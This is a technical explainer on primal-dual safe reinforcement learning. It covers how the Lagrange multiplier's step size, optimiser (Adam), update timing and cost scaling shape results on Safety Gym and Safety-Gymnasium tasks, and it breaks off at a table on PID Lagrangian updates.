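# How step sizes, timescales and cost scaling change the results of primal-dual safe reinforcement learning

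## The constrained problem and the settings it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep the number of unwanted events below a threshold, which the designer fixes in advance. Primal-dual methods are one family of algorithms for this problem. They train the agent's behaviour together with a number called the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily unwanted events weigh against reward. The multiplier has to settle during training, and where and how it settles depends on several settings that the mathematics of the problem does not determine.

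### One robot and one budget

In one example, a small robot on a flat floor earns reward for driving to a marked goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Hazards lie between the goals. These are circular zones that the robot can drive through but should avoid. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and each episode has a new random layout. The designer accepts an average of 25 time steps per episode in contact with hazards.

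The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action, given the robot's sensor readings. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, and J_R(π) is its average under π. The cost is a separate signal, here 1 for every time step in a hazard and 0 otherwise, and J_C(π) is its average total per episode. The cost budget d is 25 time steps, not visits to hazards, so a robot that stalls inside one hazard for 25 steps has used all of it.

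A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to make this the common formalism for safe exploration; they describe the threshold as "a human-selected hyperparameter". With one cost the problem reads:

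maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Because J_C is an average, a policy that spends 50 steps in hazards in half its episodes and none in the other half satisfies the constraint exactly.

Papers also differ in how they add up cost. Ray and colleagues sum it over the episode without discounting. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define cost with a discount factor γ, so an event t steps ahead has weight γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a steady rate of 25 per 1,000 steps gives a discounted total of only about 2.5, so a budget of 25 would be ten times as loose. In practice the multiplier update usually uses the undiscounted total, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the standard update in this form.

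### Why the penalty moves

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual, but that penalty can be too small. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a plain-language account of the work by Ray and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

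In theory, a well-chosen fixed penalty weight can do more or less the same job as an adjustable multiplier. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, find that fixed weights and constraints give the same set of best trade-offs. But nobody knows beforehand which weight corresponds to which budget. Too small a weight gives an unsafe policy, and too large a weight can give one that is safe because it never reaches the goal. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed weight takes no account of safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. An adjustable multiplier only partly solves this last problem, since it commonly starts near zero and rises after violations have happened.

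The Lagrangian puts the constraint and the adjustable fine into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The goal is to find a policy that maximises L when the multiplier λ is set to minimise it. If a policy is within budget, J_C − d is zero or negative, so λ = 0 minimises L and leaves the return J_R. If the policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit. The solution is therefore a policy with the highest return among those within budget.

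Ray and colleagues write the problem in this order, with the policy in the outer optimization and the multiplier in the inner one. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the open-source library OmniSafe, reverses the order. The reversed version is the dual problem, and its solution is the optimal multiplier λ*. Paternain and colleagues prove that, for the safety constraints they use, the gap between the two versions' optimal values becomes arbitrarily small if the policy class is rich enough.

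### The training loop

PPO-Lagrangian is the most common way to solve the problem in practice. It combines a learned multiplier with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's popularity as a baseline to the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, who combined the two, and to that benchmark's successor. It also notes that the method adds little code to ordinary PPO. Each round of PPO-Lagrangian has four steps.

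1. Collect episodes. The current policy runs for a fixed number of time steps: 30,000 in most of the experiments by Ray and colleagues, which makes 30 episodes, and 20,000 in those by Ji and colleagues.
2. Estimate the violation. Average the total cost of the completed episodes and subtract the budget: g = J_C − d.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + ηg), where η is the dual step size.
4. Update the policy on reward minus λ times cost. Two neural networks predict future reward and future cost. By comparing what happened with these predictions, the algorithm computes for each action a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which measure how much more reward or cost the action brought than the policy's average. PPO then raises the probability of actions with a high A_R − λA_C.

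Step 3 is the gradient update. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −g, so a gradient descent step of size η adds ηg to λ. Cutting λ off at zero prevents the penalty from becoming a bonus.

Implementations differ in whether they update the multiplier before or after the policy, which shifts the multiplier update by only one round. OmniSafe's explanation puts it after the policy update, but the list of functions on the same page puts it before. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the policy first. The estimate in step 2 varies more. TD3-Lagrangian applies the same idea to TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), TD3-Lagrangian takes the estimate from the cost network's predictions at fresh starting states, so any error in that network passes into λ.

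As an invented example, suppose d = 25, η = 0.002 and λ starts at 0. The robot can take a shortcut through a hazard, which adds 0.9 reward and 10 time steps of contact.

| Round | Mean cost | Violation g | λ before | λ after | Net value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1 |

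In round 1 the robot ignores hazards and the multiplier jumps to 0.07. Shortcuts with a smaller gain than this one are no longer worth taking, so cost falls to 40, but the robot still takes this one. In round 2 the multiplier keeps rising even though cost is falling, because the update depends on how far cost exceeds the budget, not on whether cost is rising or falling. At 0.10 the policy drops this shortcut too, and cost falls to 15. That is below the budget of 25, so the policy gives up return it could have earned. The multiplier then falls to 0.08, which makes the shortcut worth taking again. If nothing damps this cycle, cost will swing around 25 without settling there.

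The gradient update does limit the average violation. Each update sets λ to at least its previous value plus ηg, so after N rounds the mean violation is at most (λ_N − λ0)/(ηN), where λ0 is the initial multiplier and λ_N the latest one. In the example that is 0.08/(0.002 × 3) = 13.3, which equals the mean of 35, 15 and −10. If λ stays bounded, this limit shrinks to zero as N grows. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for a capped multiplier that responds to g/d, the violation as a fraction of the budget. They point out that it doesn't make any single policy safe. For example, a run whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 forever would still satisfy the guarantee on the average.

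### The settings

The loop needs values for all of the following before it can run.

- The dual step size η decides how far the multiplier moves for a given violation.
- The initial multiplier λ0 decides how cautious the policy is in the first rounds.
- The parameterisation decides whether a step adds to λ or multiplies it: *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, works with the logarithm of λ, which keeps the multiplier positive.
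- A cap on λ decides how heavy the penalty can become when the policy keeps missing the budget.
- The policy step size p, together with the number of policy updates per multiplier update, decides how fully the policy adapts to one value of λ before the next arrives (the theory generally wants a slow multiplier).
- The units of reward and cost decide what a given λ means, since multiplying every reward by ten makes the same trade-off require a λ ten times as large.
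- The cost budget d decides which policies count as safe in the first place.

The effect of a published value of η depends on the optimiser. SafePO, the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with their benchmark, sets λ0 = 0.001 and η = 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian, with a policy step size of 0.0003. It updates the multiplier with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step has a length of about η, so λ rises from 0.001 to roughly 0.036 whether the robot is 35 or 3.5 over budget. With the same η and a violation of 35, the plain rule would add about 1.2 to λ. SafePO's multi-agent version uses plain gradient steps with η = 0.78.

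The units of reward and cost can also change unnoticed. OmniSafe has separate settings for normalising rewards, normalising costs and standardising each kind of advantage, and any of them can alter how much reward one unit of cost is worth at a given λ.

Both libraries come with warnings about these settings. According to OmniSafe's documentation, a large λ0 or η is likely to lead to low reward, and small values to constraint violations. Ji and colleagues expect oscillation from a large η and slow convergence from a small one. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, not measurements, and they differ somewhat on the problem a large η causes. There are also few updates in which to correct a poorly chosen λ0. OmniSafe's example run has 10 million time steps at 20,000 per round, so the multiplier is updated only 500 times.

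### The test tasks

Most experiments on these settings use one of two benchmark suites. Safety Gym, from Ray and colleagues at OpenAI, has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Their tasks are to reach goals (Goal), press the right buttons (Button) or push a box to a target (Push). Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. PointGoal1, the example above, is therefore the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. Besides hazards, the suite contains fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The cost is 1 in any time step with an unsafe contact, however many contacts there are.

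Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium as the successor to Safety Gym after one of Safety Gym's software dependencies lost its maintainers' support. It keeps the navigation tasks, adds robots, and introduces velocity tasks, in which a simulated body such as Ant, HalfCheetah or Swimmer earns more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it exceeds a speed limit. Ji and colleagues also object to Safety Gym's all-or-nothing cost, arguing that a hard knock against a vase should count for more than a light one and that simultaneous contacts should add up. With graded costs like these, a budget of 25 no longer corresponds to 25 unsafe time steps.

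The budget has hardly changed. Ray and colleagues used 25 for every constrained run in 2019, Ji and colleagues used the same value in 2023, and Simsir and colleagues used it in October 2026 for all but one of the methods they compared on ten tasks.

The first benchmark results were good on safety and poor on reward. On average across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds each, PPO-Lagrangian cut constraint violation to under 3 percent of unconstrained PPO's but kept only 24 percent of unconstrained PPO's return. On the Doggo tasks it kept essentially none of the return. Ray and colleagues had tuned the settings by hand and cautioned against reading the scores as the best each method could do.

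The tables from Ji and colleagues allow a closer look, because they list a single set of multiplier settings for PPO-Lagrangian across all tasks.

| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.3 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 32.6 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Swimmer velocity | 121 | 171 | 68 | 27.7 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7,014 | 933 | 3,025 | 0.0 |

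These averages come without error bars, so a small difference, such as Swimmer's 27.7 against 25, may be noise. The other gaps are larger. PPO-Lagrangian ends well over budget on PointGoal1 and uses less than half the budget on CarGoal1. RCPO, another Lagrangian method in the same table, reached a return of 18.5 on CarGoal1 at a cost of 21.5.

The table also shows roughly how much the tasks differ in raw units. PPO-Lagrangian gave up about 0.37 of return for each unit of cost it removed on CarGoal1, and about 4.3 on HalfCheetah. Neither figure is the optimal multiplier, but they suggest that λ may have to reach a value about ten times larger on HalfCheetah, even though it starts at 0.001 and moves with the same step size on both tasks.

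## The optimal multiplier and how sharply results depend on it

The figures of 0.37 for CarGoal1 and 4.3 for HalfCheetah are the average reward given up per unit of cost removed between an unconstrained policy and a constrained one. The optimal multiplier λ* is the marginal rate at the budget. A slightly wrong λ still leaves the policy's cost close to the budget if this rate changes quickly with cost, but can leave it very far from the budget if the rate hardly changes.

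### The multiplier as a slope

Let F(C) be the highest return that any policy can achieve at an average cost of C. The graph of F is the return–cost frontier. At a fixed multiplier λ, training pushes the policy towards the point on the frontier where F(C) − λC is largest. If the frontier is smooth and flattens as cost rises, its slope at that point equals λ, because return rises by more than λ per unit of cost before that point and by less than λ after it. The multiplier that holds the policy at a budget d is therefore the slope of the frontier at d, λ* = F′(d).

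For example, if F(C) = 10√C, its slope is 5/√C. At a budget of 25, the best return is 50 and λ* is 1. At a budget of 4, the best return is 20 and λ* is 2.5. Loosening the budget from 25 to 26 would add about 0.99 to the best return, and loosening it from 4 to 5 would add about 2.4, so λ* is roughly the return gained from one more unit of budget.

The dual problem gives the same answer. At a fixed λ the policy settles at C = 25/λ², and the Lagrangian there equals 25/λ + λd. That expression is smallest at λ = 5/√d, where its value is 10√d, exactly the return at the budget. (If the budget is larger than the cost of the best unconstrained policy, the constraint has no effect and λ* is 0.)

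Over the full set of policies, the frontier never gets steeper as cost rises. Suppose one policy has cost 0 and return 0, and another has cost 50 and return 60. Choosing between them with a coin toss before each episode gives an average cost of 25 and an average return of 30, so F(25) is at least 30. The same holds for any two policies and any odds, so the frontier never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this by showing that a single policy can reproduce the mixture without the coin. They assume bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, and under these assumptions the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value.

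Some frontiers have corners. If each unit of cost up to 25 adds 2 to the reward and each further unit adds 0.5, then any λ between 0.5 and 2 gives a policy with a cost of exactly 25. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) gives the general rule, in a proof about a different constrained problem, that the multiplier can be any slope between those on the two sides of the corner. A designer whose budget is at a corner therefore doesn't need to set λ precisely.

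### Straight frontiers

On the square-root frontier, a λ that is 10 percent too low gives a cost of 30.9 instead of 25, which many designers could accept. The error grows as the frontier gets closer to a straight line. For frontiers of the form F(C) = aC^k, with k between 0 and 1, the cost at a fixed λ is proportional to λ^(−1/(1−k)). A 1 percent error in λ therefore changes the cost by about 2 percent when k = 0.5 and by about 10 percent when k = 0.9.

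| Frontier (budget 25) | Cost if λ is 10% too low | Cost at λ* | Cost if λ is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10√C | 30.9 | 25 | 20.7 |
| aC^0.9 | 71.7 | 25 | 9.6 |
| Straight line | the maximum | anything | the minimum |

As an example of the last row, let F(C) = 2C for costs between 0 and 50. At a fixed λ the policy maximises (2 − λ)C. At λ = 1.9 each unit of cost brings a net gain of 0.1, so the best policy has a cost of 50. At λ = 2.1 each unit brings a net loss, so the best policy has a cost of 0. At λ = 2 all costs from 0 to 50 score the same. A policy with cost 25 and return 50 exists, but no fixed multiplier favours it over all the others.

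Someone who tunes λ by hand on such a task will see a cost of 50, raise λ, see a cost of 0, and lower λ again. They will close in on the correct value, 2, without ever getting a cost of 25.

This case is common. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight pieces joined at corners, and a budget chosen for other reasons will nearly always fall inside a straight piece. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. With λ fixed, the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. But constrained problems often have only randomising solutions, and in those cases several policies must tie for optimal at λ*.

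In their example, a robot monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It earns reward for time at the base but must spend at least a third of its time in each region. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

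The requirements set a minimum time in each region, so each multiplier works as a bonus for time spent there. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which is the most the rules allow. If the multiplier for R1 is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in R1 forever. If both equal 1, every step gives the same total reward wherever the robot is, so all policies are optimal, including those that violate the requirements.

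### Why a moving multiplier can still hold the budget

A multiplier that keeps moving back and forth across the tie can meet the budget on average. In the earlier example, the frontier is F(C) = 2C and the budget is 25. If η is 0.002 and the policy adapts fully after every update, then at λ = 1.98 the policy goes to a cost of 50, a violation of +25, and λ rises by 0.05 to 2.03. The policy then drops to a cost of 0, a violation of −25, and λ falls back to 1.98. This cycle repeats forever, with an average cost of 25 and an average return of 50, which is the point on the frontier that no fixed λ could single out. Each individual policy still has a cost of either 0 or 50, and a smaller η would reduce the swing in λ but not the swing in cost.

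Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrated this on the monitoring problem. They trained a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, so that it could respond at once to any values. They then ran it for 1,000 stretches of ten steps while the multipliers changed. The policy switched between never staying in R1 and always staying there. No single stretch met the requirement of a third exactly, but the average over all of them did. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that, in general, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints and the average return is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the most by which any one step's reward can differ from its required average.

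Like the limit on the average violation, this guarantee does not cover any single policy, so a designer who deploys the final network may find that it is over or under the budget. In theory, the designer could fix this by storing every policy and drawing one at random for each episode, but that requires keeping a copy of the network for every update, which they call impractical.

In ordinary primal-dual training, the policy doesn't adapt fully between multiplier updates. It may be only partway to a cost of 50 when λ crosses 2 and the incentive reverses, so cost can stay nearer the budget than in the idealised cycle. The lag can also make violations larger. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy alongside the multipliers, the multiplier for R1 crossed 1 after roughly 382,000 stretches, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. By then the multiplier had climbed higher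 than necessary, and the temporary violations were larger than with the pre-trained policy.

### Fixed weights in practice

A fixed weight is hard to choose even on a well-curved frontier. Paternain and colleagues remark in their proof of zero duality gap that tuning the weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints across deep learning, adds that a budget has the same units as the cost it limits. A designer can judge whether 25 time steps in hazards is too many, but can't judge a λ of 1 in the same way. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova makes much the same complaint about weighted sums of training objectives in general, and in a follow-up post asks for settings clear enough to get the preferred result in one attempt.

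A weight is also tuned for a particular budget. On the square-root frontier, if a designer tightens the budget from 25 to 4 but leaves λ at 1, the cost will stay at 25.

Fixed multipliers can do well once they are tuned. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a fixed and an adaptive multiplier in five environments, using the same trained network for both. The fixed value was the λ with the fewest violations on training tasks among those that did not clearly reduce return. It was 0.3 in three environments, 1 in PointGoal and 10 in Ant. On the test tasks the two versions were close. In CarGoal the fixed multiplier had a cost of 13.3 and a return of 0.484, against 11.8 and 0.461 for the adaptive one. In Ant the fixed multiplier had lower cost and lower return. With three seeds, these differences don't show that either is better. The selection rule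 also did not require the fixed value to hit a particular cost, which is the hard part of tuning when there is a budget.

### A sweep over fixed multipliers

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct measurement of how results depend on λ. The first version appeared in October 2025, and a much larger revision in March 2026 uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are level 1 navigation tasks for the Point robot: Goal, Button, Push and Circle. In Circle, the robot earns reward for driving round a circle and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary. The other four are the velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

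On each task they trained PPO at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 percent above the one before. They ran ten seeds per value for 35 million time steps each, and averaged return and cost over the last 5 percent of training. One run took about 23 core-hours, so finding λ* this way takes about 5,750 core-hours per task.

The frontiers they plotted have different shapes.

- On Circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. Tightening the budget within the steep part costs a great deal of return, while loosening it beyond 20 gains very little.
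- On Button, the slope is about the same everywhere, which makes it the closest of the three to the straight frontier.
- On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier, because the coin-toss argument rules out a slope that increases again at higher cost. Mixing a policy from the low end of the flat stretch with one from beyond it would beat the policies in between. The curve shows what PPO reached in 35 million steps, which on this task was evidently short of the best achievable return. On Hopper and Push, return also rose slightly as λ increased over some short ranges. Spoor and colleagues suspect that this comes from smoothing over seeds that vary a lot.

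The first version covered only the four navigation tasks, with smaller networks, and reported that none of their return–cost curves "exhibit a clear Pareto frontier", apparently because they were nearly straight where one would expect a bend. λ* rose with difficulty from Circle to Goal to Button but fell for Push, which the paper rates as the hardest task, so difficulty is a poor guide to λ*.

### Missing the budget at the "optimal" value

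Spoor and colleagues drew a smoothed curve of cost against λ for each task, took the λ at which it crossed a given budget as λ*, and trained ten seeds at that value. If λ* worked as intended, the cost of these runs would match the budget. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of cost across seeds, next to the budgets they recommend for future experiments.

| Task | Cost at λ* for budget 25 | Cost at λ* for a second budget | Recommended budgets |
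|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4.75 ± 3.93 | 3.91 ± 2.60 (budget 10) | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 8.49 ± 4.84 (budget 10) | 15, 40 |
| Button | 14.11 ± 4.93 | 11.39 ± 2.08 (budget 10) | 50, 150 |
| Push | 28.05 ± 5.85 | 11.88 ± 2.42 (budget 10) | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 6.31 ± 6.25 | 429 ± 199 (budget 400) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 2.96 ± 3.82 | 410 ± 319 (budget 400) | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 284 ± 428 (budget 400) | 5, 400 |
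| Ant | 0.52 ± 0.95 | 506 ± 296 (budget 400) | 5, 400 |

With a budget of 25, only the Goal and Push runs had costs close to the budget. On Circle the runs used less than a fifth of it, and the λ* for a budget of 10 gave almost the same cost as the λ* for 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute small departures from the frontier to smoothing, which may also explain the missed budgets. If cost drops abruptly between two neighbouring values of λ, a smoothed curve falls more gradually and can cross 25 at a λ where the actual cost has already dropped.

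The miss on Circle reduced return only slightly. Return was 45.2, compared with 46.1 for the best learned multiplier in the same comparison, which used nearly the whole budget. A flat frontier would produce this result, because it makes cost hard to control but also means that errors in cost have little effect on return.

The velocity tasks at a budget of 400 look worse. On HalfCheetah the mean cost was 284 and the standard deviation 428. Cost can't be negative, so a standard deviation that large requires a few runs with very high cost among many with low cost. For example, three runs at about 930 and seven near zero would give a mean of about 280 and a standard deviation of about 430, with no run near the mean. A cost of 930 is roughly that of unconstrained PPO on this task in the tables from Ji and colleagues. The individual runs may have been distributed differently, but the numbers are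 consistent with a straight frontier, where nothing holds a policy at λ* to an intermediate cost and the seed determines which end it reaches.

Training on Ant failed in a different way at the budget of 25. The cost was low, but the mean return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run collapsed.

Button is a counterexample. It has the nearly straight frontier, yet its runs ended at 11.4 and 14.1, with moderate spread, rather than at the extremes. Near a tie, the objective pushes the policy only weakly in either direction, and 35 million steps may not be enough for it to reach an end of the frontier.

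Large variance between seeds does not by itself show that results are highly sensitive to λ, although Spoor and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. Runs can differ widely at a given λ because training is unreliable, even if changing λ by 10 percent would hardly shift their average. The jumps in cost between nearby values of λ would be better evidence.

### What the sweep's λ measures

Before each policy update in the revised sweep, Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by a factor β, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. The reward gradient and the rescaled cost gradient therefore have equal weight at λ = 1. They do this to give λ a comparable meaning on tasks with different units. The effective multiplier on the original cost gradient is λβ, which changes during training as β does, so λ is not the slope of the plotted frontier.

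The rescaling may contribute to the sharpness. With exact gradients, the rescaled return gradient and the λ-weighted cost gradient have equal length only at λ = 1, so they can cancel only there while return or cost can still improve. At any λ below 1, each small step would raise return until it could rise no further, and at any λ above 1, each small step would lower cost. The policy would go to one end of the frontier, whether the frontier was curved or straight. Real gradients are noisy estimates, and the noise adds to their length, which is probably why the sweep found intermediate costs. A steep change in cost in these experiments therefore doesn't by itself prove that the task's frontier is straight, and someone using PPO-Lagrangian without the rescaling can't reuse these values of λ*.

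The recommended budgets depend less on this, since Spoor and colleagues chose them from the slope of return against cost. They generally picked one budget where the curve is steep and another where it is flatter, so that an algorithm has to handle both. None of the recommended values is the usual 25. On Circle, 25 falls just inside the flat region, where methods with quite different costs earn nearly the same return. The case for choosing 50 and 150 in particular is weaker for Button, because the slope of its curve hardly changes.

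All of these curves come from PPO. Spoor and colleagues also ran a preliminary five-seed sweep on Circle with SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from stored experience. SAC's frontier had a different shape and a less favourable trade-off than PPO's. The true frontier depends only on the task, so SAC's curve falls short of it, and PPO's may too. A λ* or a budget chosen from one algorithm's curve may therefore not suit another algorithm.

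## The multiplier's learning rate

Most papers call the dual step size η the multiplier's learning rate, and its published values range from 0.00001 to 0.78. Much of that range comes from differences in how often algorithms update λ, how they measure the constraint violation, and which optimiser they use to turn the violation into a step.

### A running sum

The gradient update adds ηg to λ in every round. After N rounds, therefore,

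λ_N = λ0 + η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N),

as long as the cut-off at zero never comes into play. In the earlier example with the shortcut through a hazard, the violations of +35, +15 and −10 add up to 40, and 0.002 × 40 gives the final λ of 0.08. When the cut-off does act, the sum starts again from zero, and λ is then η times the violation accumulated since that point. Low cost early in training, while λ is at zero, therefore doesn't offset later violations.

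*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that this is integral control, in which the controller sets its output from the accumulated error rather than the current error. The accumulated error grows until the current error changes sign, so λ peaks when cost falls below the budget. In a regular oscillation, λ trails cost by a quarter of a cycle, and the paper shows a training run with this lag.

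The sum also determines how much violation a run must accumulate before λ climbs from 0 to λ*, which is λ*/η in total. If λ* is 1 and η is 0.002, the total is 500, or 20 rounds at 25 over budget. If η is ten times smaller, reaching λ* takes 200 rounds at the same excess. A larger η brings λ to λ* after less total violation, although λ may then overshoot.

The multiplier can take much longer to fall than to rise. Cost can't be negative, so with a budget of 25 the violation can't go below −25, but can go far above +25. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 933 on HalfCheetah. One round at that cost adds 908 to the sum of violations, and removing it takes 37 rounds with zero cost.

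### Why 0.035 and 0.00001 can both be reasonable

SafePO, the library from Ji and colleagues, uses η = 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses η = 0.00001 for a Lagrangian method built on TD3. Under the plain gradient update, a violation of 25 adds 0.875 to λ at the larger rate. At the smaller rate it adds 0.00025, so λ takes 4,000 such updates to rise by 1.

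But the two algorithms update λ at very different intervals. PPO-Lagrangian updates it once per batch of 20,000 time steps. The TD3 version takes each gradient step on a random sample of 256 time steps from its stored experience, and it updates λ along with these steps rather than once per batch of episodes. It updates the policy at every second gradient step. If it updates λ equally often and takes one gradient step per time step, it updates λ 10,000 times in the 20,000 time steps that PPO-Lagrangian takes to update it once.

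The violation is also measured differently. Zhang and colleagues compare the cost network's prediction of future cost, discounted at 0.99 per step, with a limit of 0.1. If a robot touches hazards in 50 of every 1,000 time steps, its cost per episode is 25 over the usual budget. Its discounted future cost is about 5, so the violation in the TD3 version is about 4.9. Over 20,000 time steps, 10,000 updates of that size add 0.49 to λ at η = 0.00001, compared with 0.875 for one plain update at η = 0.035. The changes in λ therefore differ by less than a factor of two, although the values of η differ by a factor of 3,500.

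### What Adam changes

SafePO updates λ with Adam, which takes steps of η × m/√v, where m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Adam corrects both averages for the short history at the start, so on the first step m equals the gradient g and v equals g². The ratio m/√v is then just the sign of g, so the first step has length η whatever the size of the violation.

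This happened in two training runs logged in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. The runs, in the driving simulator MetaDrive, started with violations of 45.45 and 150.40. In both, the multiplier λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

If the violation stays constant, all later steps also have length η, so λ rises in a straight line and takes about 29 updates to reach 1, however large the violation is. At that rate, λ takes 11 updates to reach 0.37, the rough figure for return given up per unit of cost on CarGoal1. It takes 123 updates, or nearly 2.5 million time steps, to reach 4.3, the rough figure for HalfCheetah. When the violation varies, steps can be somewhat longer or much shorter than η. In the logged runs, λ changed by less than 0.046 per update for η = 0.035 and by less than 0.082 for η = 0.07.

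Adam also delays the response when the violation changes sign. Suppose a run is 25 over budget for 50 updates, and then cost drops to zero, so the violation flips from +25 to −25. The plain rule lowers λ at the next update. With the usual settings, Adam's average m keeps 90 percent of its previous value at each update, so it stays positive for a while after the flip. λ therefore rises for six more updates, by about 0.08 in total. It returns to its earlier value 14 updates after the flip, or 280,000 time steps at SafePO's batch size.

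The delay is longer if the early violations were large. If the violation is +400 for 50 updates and then switches to −25, λ keeps rising for 26 more updates and gains about 0.27. It then falls by only about 0.003 per update. Each update usually keeps 99.9 percent of the previous value of the average v, so the large early violations still contribute to v throughout a run of 500 updates and make every later step smaller.

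SafePO's results on the velocity tasks roughly fit a multiplier that rises too far and comes down slowly. Unconstrained PPO had costs of about 900 or more on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian's final costs were 5.4, 0.0 and 4.9 on the first three, far under the budget of 25, but 19.0 on Humanoid. On Hopper and Swimmer, where unconstrained costs were lower (543 and 171), it finished at 22.3 and 27.7. This is only a possible explanation, because there are just six averages and Ji and colleagues don't report λ.

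### Replaying the multiplier from logs

The update uses only the recorded violations, so anyone with a run's cost log can recompute the path of λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* did this in September 2026 to test an extra term in the update, based on scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. During training, CLIP compared images of the scene with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to crash. The algorithm averaged the scores over a batch, subtracted 0.5, multiplied the result by a small weight (0.01 in most runs) and added it to the violation.

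The logs covered 8,572 updates from 189 runs. The added term never exceeded 0.0049, while the median size of the violation was 15.2, about 3,000 times larger. With Adam, a term that small can noticeably change the first step only if it changes the sign of the violation. It never reversed a sign, but in four updates the cost exactly equalled the budget, so the violation was zero and the added term alone determined the sign.

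The recomputed λ matched the recorded λ to within 0.0000007, confirming that the replay used the right rule. Removing the CLIP term changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. The paper calls this effect on λ negligible, a judgment that does not cover λ's effect on the policy.

A replay holds the costs fixed, so it can't show what would have happened if a different λ had led to a different policy. This matters little for a small term, but it means that replaying old logs can't test a new value of η, because the policy would have produced different costs. In the paper's new runs without the CLIP term, the final cost was 40.7, compared with 40.2 with the term. With three seeds each, that comparison could only have detected a large effect.

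### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues kept the running sum and added two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × g + K_I × I + K_D × D).

Here g is the current violation, and I is the running sum of violations, kept from falling below zero. D is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the names of the three terms. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the gradient update with λ0 = 0 and η = K_I.

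The next table applies the rule to the costs from the shortcut example, with K_I = 0.002 and K_D = 0.

| Round | Mean cost | Violation g | Running sum I | λ with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
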